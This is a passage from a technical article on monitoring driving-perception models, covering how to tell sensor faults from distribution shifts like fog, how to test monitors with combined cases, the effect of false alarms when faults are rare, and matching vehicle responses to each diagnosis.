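Either a distribution shift or a fault can increase the middle part. Cai and colleagues keep the model fixed, so in their setting this part reflects a change in the world or in the labels. In a vehicle, a software fault that makes the detector worse on the same images would also increase it. A dirty lens is also a fault, but it changes the images themselves, so its effect may appear among the new inputs, together with that of fog. Replaying stored images can help explain the middle part, and sensor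 tests can help with the other two.

The choice of inputs also affects the split. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use in satellite images, using each model's own internal features as the inputs. The standard model lost accuracy mainly because the features had changed. The other model, which had been trained to produce similar features for old and new images, lost less accuracy from changed features but more from a changed relation between features and answers, and it was no better overall. For a vehicle, recorded weather, time of day and location are a useful second set of inputs, because a fault in the detector can't alter them.

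The split can still point to a suitable repair, as three experiments on predicting employment from census data show. In the first, familiar but difficult cases had become more common, and giving them more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In the second, the training data had included no one over 25, and adding new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, the relation between the inputs and employment had changed because the model lacked information about education, and adding that information raised accuracy from 61% to 70%.

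### Testing whether a monitor finds the right cause

If a monitor is meant to distinguish faults from shifts, engineers should test it with neither present, with each alone, and with both together. They can introduce faults by freezing frames, corrupting data in the software, or putting dirt on a real lens. They can introduce shifts by adding fog or using recordings made in real fog.

If only the foggy images have been edited, a monitor can score well by detecting traces of editing and reporting a shift. The images without fog should therefore include no-change edits and harmless edits, such as a recoloured parked car. The correct diagnosis for a harmless edit without a fault is "neither". Some of the fog and some of the dirt should be real, because a monitor might otherwise learn to tell one piece of editing software from another.

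The result should be a confusion matrix of causes. This invented one covers 250 short sequences of each kind:

| True cause | "Neither" | "Fault" | "Shift" | "Both" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 225 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Fault | 20 | 180 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Shift | 15 | 30 | 175 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 5 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 25 |

The monitor detected a problem in 710 of the 750 sequences that had one (95%), but identified the right cause in only 415 (55%). The most worrying errors are in the last row, where the monitor reported only a shift in 90 of the 250 sequences with both problems. In those cases, the vehicle would have adapted to the fog and kept driving with the fault. A test without combined cases would have missed this weakness. Engineers should also keep some kinds of fault, weather and location out of the monitor's training data, to test whether it can identify causes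 it wasn't trained on.

### A paired monitor that needs a clean image

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied a monitor that could warn of wrong plans from Alpamayo R1, a driving model that writes a short explanation for each path it plans. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with the original images and then after adding noise or fog or changing the brightness. The monitor raised an alarm if the wording of the explanation changed. It was meant to catch cases where the two planned paths differed by more than 5 metres.

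| Change to the images | AUROC | False alarms | Large differences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest noise | 0.873 | 4.1% | 78.7% |
| Light fog | 0.864 | 3.7% | 76.5% |
| Heavy fog | 0.749 | 10.2% | 60.0% |
| Heaviest noise | 0.681 | 27.1% | 63.3% |
| All eight changes | 0.773 | 10.2% | 64.7% |

The monitor did best under the mildest noise and worst under the heaviest, where a warning would matter most. As the paper defines it, the 5-metre figure combines the differences at all 64 points of the path, so it corresponds to a typical difference of only about 0.6 metres per point. These differences are measured against the model's own path on the clean image, which may itself be wrong.

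The monitor, as tested, could not run in a vehicle because a car driving through fog has no clean image of the same moment. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics processor. Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim to have a deployable monitor. They suggest comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large differences from the explanation alone, but had not yet tested either idea.

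Even a working version would not identify the cause. Noise resembles a sensor fault and fog is a change in the surroundings, but light noise and light fog give almost the same results. A changed explanation is a sign that the plan may be unreliable, but finding out why would require other signals.

### When faults are rare

False alarms are an even bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose a vehicle records 100,000 frames, of which 500 are affected by a fault. The monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

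| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **No fault** | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 5,425 | 94,575 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 alarms, or 8%, are true. At 10 frames per second, the recording lasts less than three hours, so a false alarm occurs every two seconds on average, which is too often for a car to brake each time.

If the vehicle reacts only when a second, independent signal with the same error rates agrees, the true alarms fall to 405 and the false ones to about 249, so 62% of the alarms are true. But the vehicle then misses 95 faulty frames instead of 50. For faults that could quickly cause a crash, it may be better to slow down slightly after one signal and take stronger action after two.

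The improvement depends on the signals being independent. If fog triggers both, the second may confirm half of the first one's false alarms. There would then be about 2,488 false alarms, and only 14% of all alarms would be true. For this reason, two novelty scores from the same image are a poor combination, and so are two neighbouring frames. Pairing a novelty score with a replay of stored images is much better, because fog can't affect the replay.

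The 500 faulty frames could all come from one dirty lens over 50 seconds. Engineers should therefore also measure how many separate faults the monitor found, how quickly it found them, and how many false alarms it raised per hour.

### Matching the response to the diagnosis

Darvishi stresses that each cause needs its own remedy, and that the wrong one can prolong a failure or make it worse. Retraining a model on images from a dirty lens leaves the fault in the lens uncorrected. Restarting the software in fog doesn't improve visibility, and it may interrupt perception when the vehicle needs it most.

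| Diagnosis | Response in the vehicle | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Slow down, clean the lens and rely more on other sensors | Find out why dirt collects there |
| Frozen or missing data | Switch to a sensor that covers the same area, or stop safely | Repair the sensor or its connection |
| Software fault | Use a separate backup system to stop safely, then restart or restore the last approved version | Correct the fault and add a case that exposes it to the stored images |
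| Long-standing weakness of the model | Slow down where the weakness is known to matter | Change the training and test again |
| Harmless shift | Keep driving | Label a sample to confirm that the error rate hasn't risen |
| Harmful shift in permitted conditions | Slow down and keep a larger distance | Collect and label new images, then retrain |
| Conditions outside the permitted domain | Hand over to a prepared driver or stop safely | Improve the rules that keep the vehicle out of them |
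| Undecided | Prepare for the most dangerous plausible cause and gather more evidence | Have people examine the recording |

The vehicle should check whether its response worked. In the earlier example, the probability of dirt is 23% if the image is still blurred after one wash. If each wash has an independent 70% chance of removing dirt, a second failed wash lowers that probability to about 9%. The vehicle should then respond as it would to fog, while still allowing for lens damage that washing can't fix.
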